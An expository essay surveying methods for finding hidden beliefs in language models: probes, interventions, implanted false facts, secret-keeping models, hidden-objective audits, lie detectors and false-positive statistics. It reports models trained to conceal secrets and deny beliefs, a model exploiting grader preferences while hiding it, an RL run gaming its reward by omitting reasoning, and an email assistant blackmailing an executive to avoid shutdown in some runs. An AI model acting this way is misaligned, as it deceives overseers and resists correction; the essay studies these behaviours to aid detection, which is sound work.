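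That control catches general damage but misses a change that affects the behaviour without going through the belief. Lowering the reading for "Ben leaked it" might also make the model more favourable to Ben, or more likely to write the word "Ben". Tasks in which the belief should have opposite effects can help. Believing that Ben leaked it should make the model less likely to name him when choosing a reviewer, but more likely to name him when deciding whose account needs a new password. A tendency to write "Ben" would push both answers the same way. The party question is still useful because its answer should stay the same. The Othello network passed a test of this kind, since its moves changed to suit the altered board.

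### Which evidence comes first

Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence cannot establish belief without a wide range of behavioural evidence. Their main example is the difference between believing a proposition and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a proposition is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, with or without believing it. An assistant might keep drafts away from Ben as a precaution, without believing that he leaked anything. Like belief, acceptance influences output, can occur in many subjects and is fairly coherent, so a state could satisfy most tests for belief and still be acceptance. They think probes are too coarse to tell the two apart.

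On their account, belief can be told apart from acceptance because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A tester could make wrongly excluding Ben more harmful without changing the evidence. If the assistant then stops excluding him, it may only have been accepting, rather than believing, that he was responsible.

The betting rule complicates this test, because an agent with a credence of 0.7 will also change its choice when the stakes change. But that agent should switch at the same point in every task, where L/(W + L) is 0.7. If the switching point differs between tasks while the evidence and goals stay the same, a fixed credence doesn't explain the choices, and acceptance becomes a better explanation. So does the view that the agent has separate sets of beliefs for different contexts, which Friedman and Duede also mention.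 Such sets of beliefs would again be hard to detect with probes.

They support their argument with a case from neuroscience. Some electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to the fish's whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish and that prey produce narrower ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. A probe trained on short factual sentences could similarly miss how a model treats a proposition when performing a task.

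Representationalists reply that behaviour alone doesn't settle what a model believes. A language model learns from text by people with many different beliefs, so it may choose as someone who believes p would because it is imitating such people. Goldstein and Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede quote, add that there is much less behavioural evidence about models than about humans, but researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Chalmers describes a similar disagreement about interpreting people. Donald Davidson tried to work out beliefs from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about a person as evidence. Purely behavioural approaches have gradually lost support.

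The gender model's training could have produced a single state that represents the user as a woman and shapes all its advice, or hundreds of separate habits that each happen to suit women. Both would produce the same answers to questions like those in training. Separate habits would not meet the working definition used here, which requires the model to treat the proposition as true in its processing as well as in its behaviour. An interpretationist might say that the difference does not matter if the habits cover every case.

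Consistent behaviour on new kinds of task, such as estimating energy needs, would make separate habits a less likely explanation, because a habit of recommending a certain screening test does not help with arithmetic. An intervention could provide stronger evidence. If changing one internal state made the health advice, the energy estimate and the answers to the two-way questions all suit a man, hundreds of separate habits would be a poor explanation. This experiment requires internal access to make the change and varied behaviour to show its effects. Friedman and Duede could accept most of this, since they think internal methods are worth pursuing but are not the main part of the inquiry.

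## Trials on models whose hidden beliefs are known

A tester who combines probes, decisions and interventions still needs to know how often the combination misses a belief that the model has or reports one that it lacks. The tester can count these errors only when somebody already knows what the model believes, and for most hidden beliefs nobody does. Researchers therefore build models with beliefs they have chosen and test their methods on those models.

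Suppose a tester implants 50 false facts in a model and writes 50 similar falsehoods without implanting them. If a probe marks 40 of the implanted facts and 3 of the others as believed, it misses 20 per cent of the implanted beliefs and has a false-positive rate of 6 per cent. With only 50 falsehoods in the second group, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere between about 1 and 17 per cent. The miss rate assumes that all 50 implants worked. If the model never came to believe ten of them, the probe may have missed nothing. The tester therefore needs evidence from a source other than the probe that the model holds each implanted belief.

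### Three families of secret-keepers

The gender model belongs to one of three families that Cywiński and colleagues built. Models in another family, also made from Gemma 2 9B, play a guessing game. Each was trained on 300 examples of giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and another 150 of refusing to say it. The remaining model, made from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, follows encoded instructions. A user might ask it to explain quantum computing, with an encoded instruction to write the answer as a dialogue. The model writes the dialogue but has been trained to hide the instruction.

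Only the gender model's secret is clearly a belief about the world. The other two secrets can also be stated as propositions ("The word is 'gold'" and "The prompt asks for a dialogue"), but the first is a fact about a game and the second is an instruction the model follows.

To compare methods of finding the secrets, the researchers used a smaller language model as an auditor. It read one conversation with the model hiding the secret, along with whatever a given method had extracted, and guessed the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. For the instruction, its score was the similarity of its best guess to the truth, on a scale from 0 to 100.

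With ordinary prompts, the auditor named the secret word 42 per cent of the time from the hints alone. Adding the logit lens's readout doubled this to 84 per cent. The gender model's conversations contained almost no clues, because the researchers had chosen questions where gender rarely matters, and the auditor scored 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Descriptions of active sparse-autoencoder features raised the score to 85 per cent, while the logit lens raised it only to 68. For the encoded instruction, the logit lens slightly lowered the auditor's score, and listing the vocabulary tokens most similar to the activations worked best, raising the score from 24 to 49 per cent.

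An auditor could do better just because it has more text to read, even if the text has nothing to do with the secret. To control for this, the researchers also gave the auditor the same kinds of information extracted from the original models, before the secret training. This generally didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. Its success rate on the secret word fell from 42 to 19 per cent when it read the original Gemma's logit-lens output.

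The researchers also tried prompts that pressed the models to reveal their secrets. Reading activations then worked less well for the secret word, because a model can refuse to say the word without using it. The two most effective techniques needed no access to the activations. One was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, and the other was to have the model continue the user's side of the conversation. Both revealed the user's gender at least 95 per cent of the time and did about as well with the encoded instruction, but they revealed the secret word in only 4 and 7 per cent of attempts. Training had strongly suppressed that one English word, teaching the model to avoid it more than to conceal a proposition. The techniques worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

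These trials measure how well an auditor finds a secret it knows exists. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for and always had to guess. The scores therefore don't show how often a method would lead someone to report a secret in a model that has none, which is the error that matters most to a tester who doesn't know whether the model has one.

### Beliefs from synthetic documents

For more varied test cases, researchers need a way to implant any proposition they like. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe a method that imitates how models originally learn facts. The researchers begin with a detailed account of a world in which the proposition is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of the usual 350. Another language model lists the main facts in the account and the kinds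 of document that might mention them, such as news articles or textbooks, then writes and revises many documents of each kind. The researchers then train the model under study on about 40,000 of these documents, as though they were part of its original training text.

After training on these documents, the model gives the false advice when a user asks about baking, even though none of the documents is a conversation. Wang and colleagues implanted false facts in several models this way, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested them with multiple-choice and open questions. In their hardest test, the model saw the true and false accounts side by side and had to choose the one more likely to be right. Belief was weaker on this test, and it declined steadily as the facts became less plausible. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve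 a physics problem, but when it saw both versions, it identified the inverse square law as the real one.

The model readily states a belief implanted this way, so the belief isn't hidden. Researchers can still use it to test a probe or a decision task, because both should detect the belief whether or not the model states it. A full test case for unexpressed belief also requires training the model to deny the belief.

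### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model might also repeat an implanted claim without believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose checking whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, sticks to it under pressure, and represents it in its activations the way it represents things it learned in ordinary training. They call the overall result the depth of a belief.

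The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a prompt, the most persuasive of 20 that another model had written. The second, AlphaEdit, directly alters selected weights to replace one association with another, much like the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The third was training on synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages because without them the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

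The 24 false facts fell into four groups, from most to least plausible:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022
- technical claims that are wrong on inspection, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
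- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

To see whether a model used the cake fact, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Very hot ovens would wear out sooner, so a model that believed the fact should give a higher estimate. Prompting and synthetic documents both passed these kinds of tests, but did less well with the most implausible facts. Editing the weights mostly failed, and could implant one consequence of a fact without the rest.

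This comparison needs the unaltered model as a baseline. Even before the researchers implanted any beliefs, Llama often gave answers that fitted the false version of recent events. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so it seemed more likely that they hadn't happened. Without the baseline, a tester would have thought the training had produced beliefs that the model already leaned towards. The researchers also left out answers that did not clearly fit either version.

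To test the beliefs under pressure, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while most beliefs from synthetic documents survived, though the most implausible ones were fragile. For another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had no consistent effect up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself.

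An ordinary truth probe tended to score both prompted facts and facts from synthetic documents as true, and the real facts they replaced as false. The prompted model fits the earlier description of acceptance better than that of belief, since it worked from the claim while the prompt was there but soon dropped it when challenged. A tester who relied on the probe, or on behaviour in related tasks, would still have concluded that the model believed the claim.

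Slocum and colleagues then made the probe's task harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and looked for any single direction that separated the false statements from the true ones. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever method had been used to implant them. They failed only on the more plausible facts implanted through synthetic documents, namely all of the later events and three of the five earlier ones.

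A difference in the activations doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one of the harder probes partly responded to how normal a text was. That probe may have detected a trace of how the model learned the fact rather than disbelief. The 20 true implants were a control for this, but nobody can match true and false documents in every respect.

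Two of these three measures are suitable for hidden beliefs, because a tester can look at related tasks and activations whatever the model says about p. The third, whether the model defends p under pressure, is not suitable if the model denies p from the start, because it then has no stated belief in p to defend.

Passing the tests also doesn't show whether a belief is the model's own or that of a character it is playing. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training a model on synthetic documents which said that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. The model then acted as if it believed the claim only when its prompt identified it as Qwen3. It had apparently learned a fact about a character and then played that character. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. Interpretationists could say that the model believes the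 claim only when playing Qwen3, but a tester needs to know that the belief depends on the persona before using such a model as a known case of belief.

### False facts placed in the prompt

Training on synthetic documents has to be repeated for every new fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a labelled field of its prompt. Each training example put a false fact in the field and followed it with a document that took the fact for granted. They included some true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat whatever was in the field as false, and some ordinary questions where the field was empty or irrelevant. They then tested the model on facts it had not trained on. When the field stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the question was how old Apple is, the trained Qwen3-8B reasoned that it remembered the founding,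 took the current year to be 2023, and answered 28 years.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the field or the prompt in the answer or the reasoning before it. This excludes replies in which the model writes "the provided facts state" and then answers as if they were true. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond the first 100 facts added about 0.1 on average.

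The same model wrote the facts behind these results and the training facts, in the same style. On false claims from two public collections, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 per cent of the facts, but its belief rate never rose above 0.2 because it nearly always mentioned where they came from. It may have been following the prompt without believing it.

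Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for signs that the model regarded the fact as false. This check doesn't depend on what the model writes. They counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, both as the model generated its answer and just after it had finished reading the field. Just after reading the field, the original model averaged 0.534 falsity words across the middle layers for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer distinguished false facts from true ones.

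For comparison, the researchers trained separate models in the usual way, each on documents about one false fact. These models averaged 0.006 for their own fact and 0.324 for the other models' false facts, so the lens could still find signs of disbelief after training on synthetic documents. The result for the model with the labelled field is harder to interpret, because its count also fell for false statements outside the field, from 1.74 to roughly 0.3, although nothing in the prompt marked those as facts to believe. Refitting the lens to the trained model gave the same results, so a poor fit probably doesn't explain the drop, but the training may have made the model less likely to flag falsehoods in general.

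The researchers also compared the lens's results with the models' behaviour. They told each model twice that it was wrong about a fact and recorded whether it kept asserting the fact. The original model did in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the trained model in 47 per cent. Across 80 facts, however, the trained model's falsity count didn't predict which ones it would keep asserting. A measure can therefore distinguish a model that believes most of its facts from one that believes almost none without helping to decide whether a model believes a particular fact.

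### Training against the measure

The trained model still sometimes mentioned the field, so Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded replies that acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose and, on some tests, matched that of models trained on a single fact.

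The researchers warn that the belief rate is harder to trust because the reward was almost identical to it. The model could have earned the reward by coming to believe the facts, or just by learning to stop mentioning the field. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little text in which to mention its source.

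The falsity count was not part of the reward, so it is a partly independent check. It stayed low after the reinforcement learning, and the model was now less likely to defend the facts with higher counts (a rank correlation of −0.37). This is some reason to think that the count still measured something relevant. If the reward had also penalised falsity words in the lens's readout, the check would have lost much of its value. Testing whether training has produced a belief requires at least one measure that the training did not use.

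Implanting a belief can have side effects that make a test's errors harder to measure. The original Qwen3-8B gave invented names, such as "the Ondari River" and "orrenite", an average probability of 1 per cent of being real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 34 per cent, and the model with the labelled field gave them 12 per cent. If a tester uses statements about invented things as examples of what the model doesn't believe, some positive results may reflect a real change in its beliefs, which would make the measured false-positive rate too high.

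A tester also can't assume that the method works for beliefs about the model's own situation. In one trial, the larger model worked as an email assistant, learned that an executive was going to shut it down, and had the chance to blackmail him. Adding a fact stating that this was a real deployment did not clearly change its behaviour. It blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs with the fact and 13 of 120 without it. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed the added fact, since it may only have been going along with its prompt.

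### Audits of hidden aims and habits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective. They used synthetic documents to give it beliefs about which habits the automated graders used in training tend to reward, then trained it further to exploit those supposed preferences and conceal that it was doing so. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter revealed habits of a model of this kind but not the aim behind them. An auditor has to discover both that the model believes graders reward a habit and that it wants the reward, since a model could hold the belief without having that aim.

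*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of test cases, consisting of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator tries to identify it using tools the researchers provide. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, so here too the best methods didn't examine the model's internals.

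The investigator's success depended greatly on how the researchers had made the model. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations, and stronger training against confession made auditing harder. A detection rate from one collection of models therefore depends on how those models were made as well as on the auditing method. The investigator is also looking for behaviours, and identifying one doesn't always reveal a belief. A model may oppose regulation without having any particular view about what regulation would do.

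### Do planted secrets resemble natural ones?

This dependence on how the models are built raises the most serious doubt about all these trials, which is that implanted beliefs may leave unusually clear traces. Beliefs from ordinary training develop over many stages and alongside everything else the model learns, while an implant usually comes from a short course of training on one subject. An early version of Cywiński and colleagues' experiment had this problem. They trained each model on its secret without mixing in unrelated conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret whatever the subject. This made methods that read activations look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. In the final version, the researchers added ten turns of unrelated conversation for every turn of secret training.

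*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses models that companies had already released. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This behaviour was not designed as a test for researchers. Qwen3, one of these models, often refuses such questions or gives false answers, but it occasionally answers correctly, which suggests that it has the information.

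The test has 90 questions on 12 subjects, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention. To compile the facts, the researchers took 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, kept the facts that appeared in at least three, and had another model check the result. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

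No method eliminated false answers. The three that worked best were giving the model plain text to continue outside the usual chat format, putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and training the model further on general examples of honesty. After this training, the smaller Qwen3 model revealed 73 per cent of the facts, up from 26 per cent. The examples did not concern the sensitive subjects, so the model must already have had the information. The first two methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

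Some of these methods seem to disrupt concealment more than they encourage honesty. Filling the prompt with random conversations also helped, as did further training on ordinary chat. This helps testers, but it may mean only that the developers' training was shallow.

A model can also write down a fact without believing it. The prompt was a document in which an unbiased AI system was about to answer, and a model that accepted the official account could still describe what such a system would write. Asking the same model to judge its false answers gives better evidence. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, Qwen3 distinguished true answers from false ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. But the results depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had contained errors, it reported errors more often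 after truthful replies than after false ones.

Probes agreed with these judgements fairly well. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on pairs in which the model gave the same factual answer, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. On the smaller model, the probes detected false political answers nearly as well as the model's own judgements did, but they did worse on the larger one. The researchers set the cut-off so that the probes would wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies. The rate may be different for truthful replies about Tiananmen Square, which differ from ordinary chat in subject and tone.

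The table compares the main methods. The numbers are Cywiński and colleagues' scores out of 100 for prompts that pressed the model to reveal its secret. Guessing the user's gender at random would score 50. The last column summarises how the methods affected the two Qwen3 models.

| Method | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender | Released Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 1 | 13 | 50 | often false or evasive |
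| Higher temperature | 2 | 23 | 60 | no data |
| Random noise in the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 | no data |
| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 18 | 56 | one of the best |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 | no data |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 | no data |
| Sparse-autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 | no clear benefit |
| Opening words of the reply | 4 | 96 | 95 | reveals more facts |
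| Continuing the user's side | 7 | 97 | 98 | worse than ordinary questions |
| Plain text outside the chat format | no data | no data | no data | one of the best |
| Further training on honesty | no data | no data | no data | one of the best |

Continuing the user's side of the conversation scored highest on all three artificial secrets but made answers worse on the released models. The smaller Qwen3 model usually broke off after a few words, while the larger one went on to write a reply that was still censored. Putting examples in the prompt showed the opposite pattern, although the two experiments used different kinds of example. A tester who chose a method by its results on the gender model would have chosen badly for Qwen3. The models and kinds of secret also differed, so artificial training may not be the only reason, but it is hard to assume that success on artificial secrets carries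 over to released models.

Released models have drawbacks as test cases too. Their developers trained them to give these answers, so they may differ from a model that starts withholding something on its own. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to questions they always refused, and this choice favours beliefs that are only partly hidden.

More importantly, the facts on the list are true, but the researchers can't be certain which of them Qwen3 believes. After the honesty training, the smaller model still didn't reveal 27 per cent of them. It may have been suppressing some and may never have learned others. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tester can't use it to calculate how often a method misses a belief that the model has.

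## From many tests to a finding

A positive result can be hard to interpret even when the tester knows the test's error rates, because the chance that it is correct also depends on how many of the candidate propositions the model believes. This section uses an invented example to show why. A tester has 10,000 candidate propositions about the people in an office, none of which the model would assert under the prompts tried. The test marks as believed 90 per cent of the propositions the model believes and 5 per cent of those it does not believe. A hit is any candidate the test marks as believed.

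These error rates are better than those of most real tests. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to deny something that their written reasoning showed they believed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. On this measure, the invented test would score 92.5 per cent and guessing would score 50. Two existing detectors had medians of 52 and 50 per cent, and the researchers' own probe had 65. A language model that read the reasoning reached 82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

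### Why most hits can be wrong

Suppose the model believes 20 of the 10,000 propositions. The tester should expect 18 true hits (90 per cent of 20) and 499 false ones (5 per cent of 9,980), so only 3.5 per cent of the 517 hits are right. If the model believed 2,000 of the propositions, the same test would produce 1,800 true hits and 400 false ones, and 82 per cent of the hits would be right. The share of propositions that the model believes is called the base rate, and testers looking for hidden beliefs usually don't know it.

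The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after a hit = odds before × (share of beliefs marked / false-positive rate)

The ratio for this test is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a hit multiplies the odds by 18. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 20 to 9,980.

The tester can apply a second test to the 517 hits, and a third to whatever remains. If both have the same error rates as the first, and all their errors are independent, the expected results are:

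| Tests passed | True hits left | False hits left | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 16.2 | 25 | 39% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 1.2 | 92% |

If a proposition passes all three tests, a tester could reasonably report that the model believes it. But the tester would miss about 5 of the 20 beliefs, because each of those fails at least one test.

### When tests share errors

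The table depends on the errors being independent, meaning that the second test is no more likely to mark a false hit from the first test than any other proposition the model doesn't believe. Two probes trained on the same statements are unlikely to meet this condition. If one responds to how plausible a sentence sounds, the other probably does too.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes an error that many probes could share. The researchers trained probes on replies from models that had been instructed to deceive. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly anyway, yet the probes scored these examples the same as successful lies. The probes had learned to detect the instruction, and another probe trained on the same examples would probably do the same.

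Using different language models as graders doesn't guarantee independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

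effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 the result is about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority, but they would still mislead anyone who counted nine votes as nine independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer.

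In the office example, if two tests have the same false-positive rate f, the chance that the second repeats a false hit from the first is

f + φ(1 − f)

With f = 0.05 and φ = 0.4, this is 43 per cent instead of 5. The next table shows what happens to the 20 beliefs and 499 false hits after a second test. It assumes that the two tests' misses are still independent.

| Correlation between false hits | False hits left | Share of hits that are right |
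|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 72 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 215 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 357 | 4% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 roughly halves the value of the second test. Testers rarely know the correlation. When it is unknown, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, which deals with medical tests in sequence, recommends trying low, moderate and high values.

According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two tests can reasonably be assumed independent only when they rest on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and detecting genetic material. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is to follow a probe with a decision task. Even then, both tests can be wrong for the same reason. If several emails repeat a rumour about Ben, for example, the rumour could raise the probe's score and affect the assistant's decisions even if the model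 doesn't believe it.

### Knowing that some are believed without knowing which

A surplus of hits can show that the model has some unexpressed beliefs, as in the earlier example of 60 marks where errors would account for about 20. If the model believes 200 of the 10,000 propositions, the tester should expect 180 true hits and 490 false ones, a total of 670. If it believes none, the expected total is 500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 21.8, assuming independent errors. A total of 670 is 7.8 standard deviations above 500, an excess that chance would almost never produce. But only 180 of the 670 hits are beliefs, so any one hit has a 27 per cent chance of being right.

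The method needs a fairly large number of beliefs. With 20, the expected total is 517, which is less than one standard deviation above 500, so a tester would see nothing unusual. The expected total reaches three standard deviations above 500 only at about 77 beliefs.

Counting hits at one cut-off discards information, because a few very high scores can reveal a small number of beliefs. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) studied how to tell whether thousands of effects are all zero or a small fraction are not. Their method, which develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey, calculates how many standard deviations the number of hits is above the number expected by chance at many cut-offs, and takes the largest excess. Suppose that at a stricter cut-off the office test detects only half of the 20 beliefs but has a false-positive rate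 of 0.1 per cent. It then gives 10 true hits and about 10 false ones, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. Trying many cut-offs makes a large excess more likely to occur by chance, so the tester has to compare the largest excess with the largest that chance alone would produce.

The excess can look more impressive than it is when the candidates are related. Suppose the 10,000 propositions come from a template that applies 20 relations to each of 500 pairs of people, and errors on propositions about the same pair have a correlation of 0.4. The variance of the total number of hits is then 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6 times as large, and the standard deviation rises from 21.8 to about 64. That puts the 670 hits only 2.7 standard deviations above the expected 500.

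### A small change in the false-positive rate

The calculation also assumes that the false-positive rate is exactly 5 per cent. If it is really 6.5 per cent, the tester should expect 650 hits from a model that believes none of the propositions, and 670 would be unremarkable.

The same sensitivity affects estimates of how many propositions the model believes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which can be written as

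share believed = (hit rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of beliefs that the test marks. For 670 hits, the estimate is 200 beliefs if f is 5 per cent, 24 if it is 6.5 per cent and 314 if it is 4 per cent. The correction is only as good as the error rates put into it. In a worked example in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a corrected difference between two conditions could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points once the researchers allowed for uncertainty about the error rates.

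Part of that uncertainty comes from the number of statements used to measure f. If the tester found the 5 per cent by running the test on 400 statements that the model does not believe, the expected number of false hits among 10,000 candidates is uncertain by about 109. Including this uncertainty reduces the excess from 7.8 standard deviations to 1.5. If the tester had used 10,000 such statements, the excess would be 5.5 standard deviations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this kind of uncertainty in a more complicated case, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar. The researchers recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, redrawing both error rates and the set of papers each time. A tester could do the same with pairs of people in the office, which would also allow for related candidates.

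A larger sample doesn't help if the statements are the wrong kind. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They used a curated collection to choose cut-offs meant to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts. With these cut-offs, linear probes flagged about 12 to 26 per cent of harmless prompts from real users. The small number of calibration prompts did not explain the difference for the detector they checked most closely. In the office, a false-positive rate of 12 per cent would produce 1,200 hits even if the model held none of the beliefs tested.

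The cut-off may also be wrong. An earlier lie-detection probe had a reported detection rate of at least 96 per cent with 1 per cent false positives. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its cut-off, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

An early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the test a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. By several estimates, only about 1 per cent of residents had antibodies, so false positives could have been a small part of the positive results or most of them. One reanalysis estimated that between 0 and 2.1 per cent of residents had antibodies.

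The hit rate does set an upper limit on f, the false-positive rate. If a test is better than guessing, f cannot exceed the overall hit rate on the same set of candidates. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used this to evaluate mass testing in Slovakia, treating every positive as false and looking for the county with the lowest upper limit on its rate of positives. In the office example, 670 hits mean that f is at most about 7 per cent, so it could still be 6.5. If the hit rate on holiday plans were only 3 per cent, the limit for that subject would be lower, but it would apply to leaks and lies only if the test had the same false-positive rate on both subjects.

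It is usually better to measure false hits on matched material. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method reads from a model's activations which of several answers the model recognises as correct. When models were told to hide answers they knew, the method picked out the right one 70 to 87 per cent of the time across eight models. Guessing would score 25 per cent, but the method scored 28 to 40 per cent on questions the models could not answer. A tester who used 25 per cent as the baseline would have mistaken some false hits for knowledge. In the office example, the tester could run the same 10,000 propositions on a copy of the model that had not read the emails. If that copy also produced about 670 hits, the emails would not explain the excess.

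Another control is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so has no beliefs to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and the standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a random network given 300 film reviews, in which some activations correlated with whether a review was favourable and a probe predicted this better than chance. Passing this control is only weak evidence that a test detects belief, because a random network also lacks the learned features, such as plausibility, that a probe is likely to confuse with belief.

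### Choosing which hits to report

A tester who wants to name specific propositions needs a rule for choosing them. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false hits among those reported. For the 517 hits in the first example, it is about 96.5 per cent. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure lets the tester set a limit on this rate in advance, such as 10 per cent.

First the tester scores n propositions that the model does not believe, and compares each candidate with them:

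p-value = (1 + number of those n that score at least as high as the candidate) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that a proposition the model doesn't believe would rarely score so high. The tester then sorts the N candidates from lowest p-value to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.10 × k / N, and reports the first k candidates.

Reporting 20 of 10,000 candidates requires p-values of at most 0.0002. With n comparison propositions, a p-value of this kind cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out, so the tester needs at least 4,999 of them. Reporting only one candidate would require at least 99,999. The p-values are not independent because they all depend on the same comparison set, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why existing procedures can still control the rate.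 The guarantee holds only if the comparison propositions resemble the candidates that the model does not believe.

The guarantee is also an average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) distinguishes the false discovery rate from the share of false hits in a single result. If a procedure produced nine lists with no false hits and one with only false hits, its false discovery rate would be 10 per cent, but someone relying on the last list would be wrong about every hit.

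None of these calculations accounts for a tester who tries many probes and keeps the one with the most striking result. If 20 probes have no real signal and their errors are independent, the best one will still typically show an excess of almost two standard deviations. A tester can avoid this by choosing the probe, layer and cut-off on one part of the material and confirming the result on another. Dingeto chose the layer this way, never fitting and evaluating the method on the same question.

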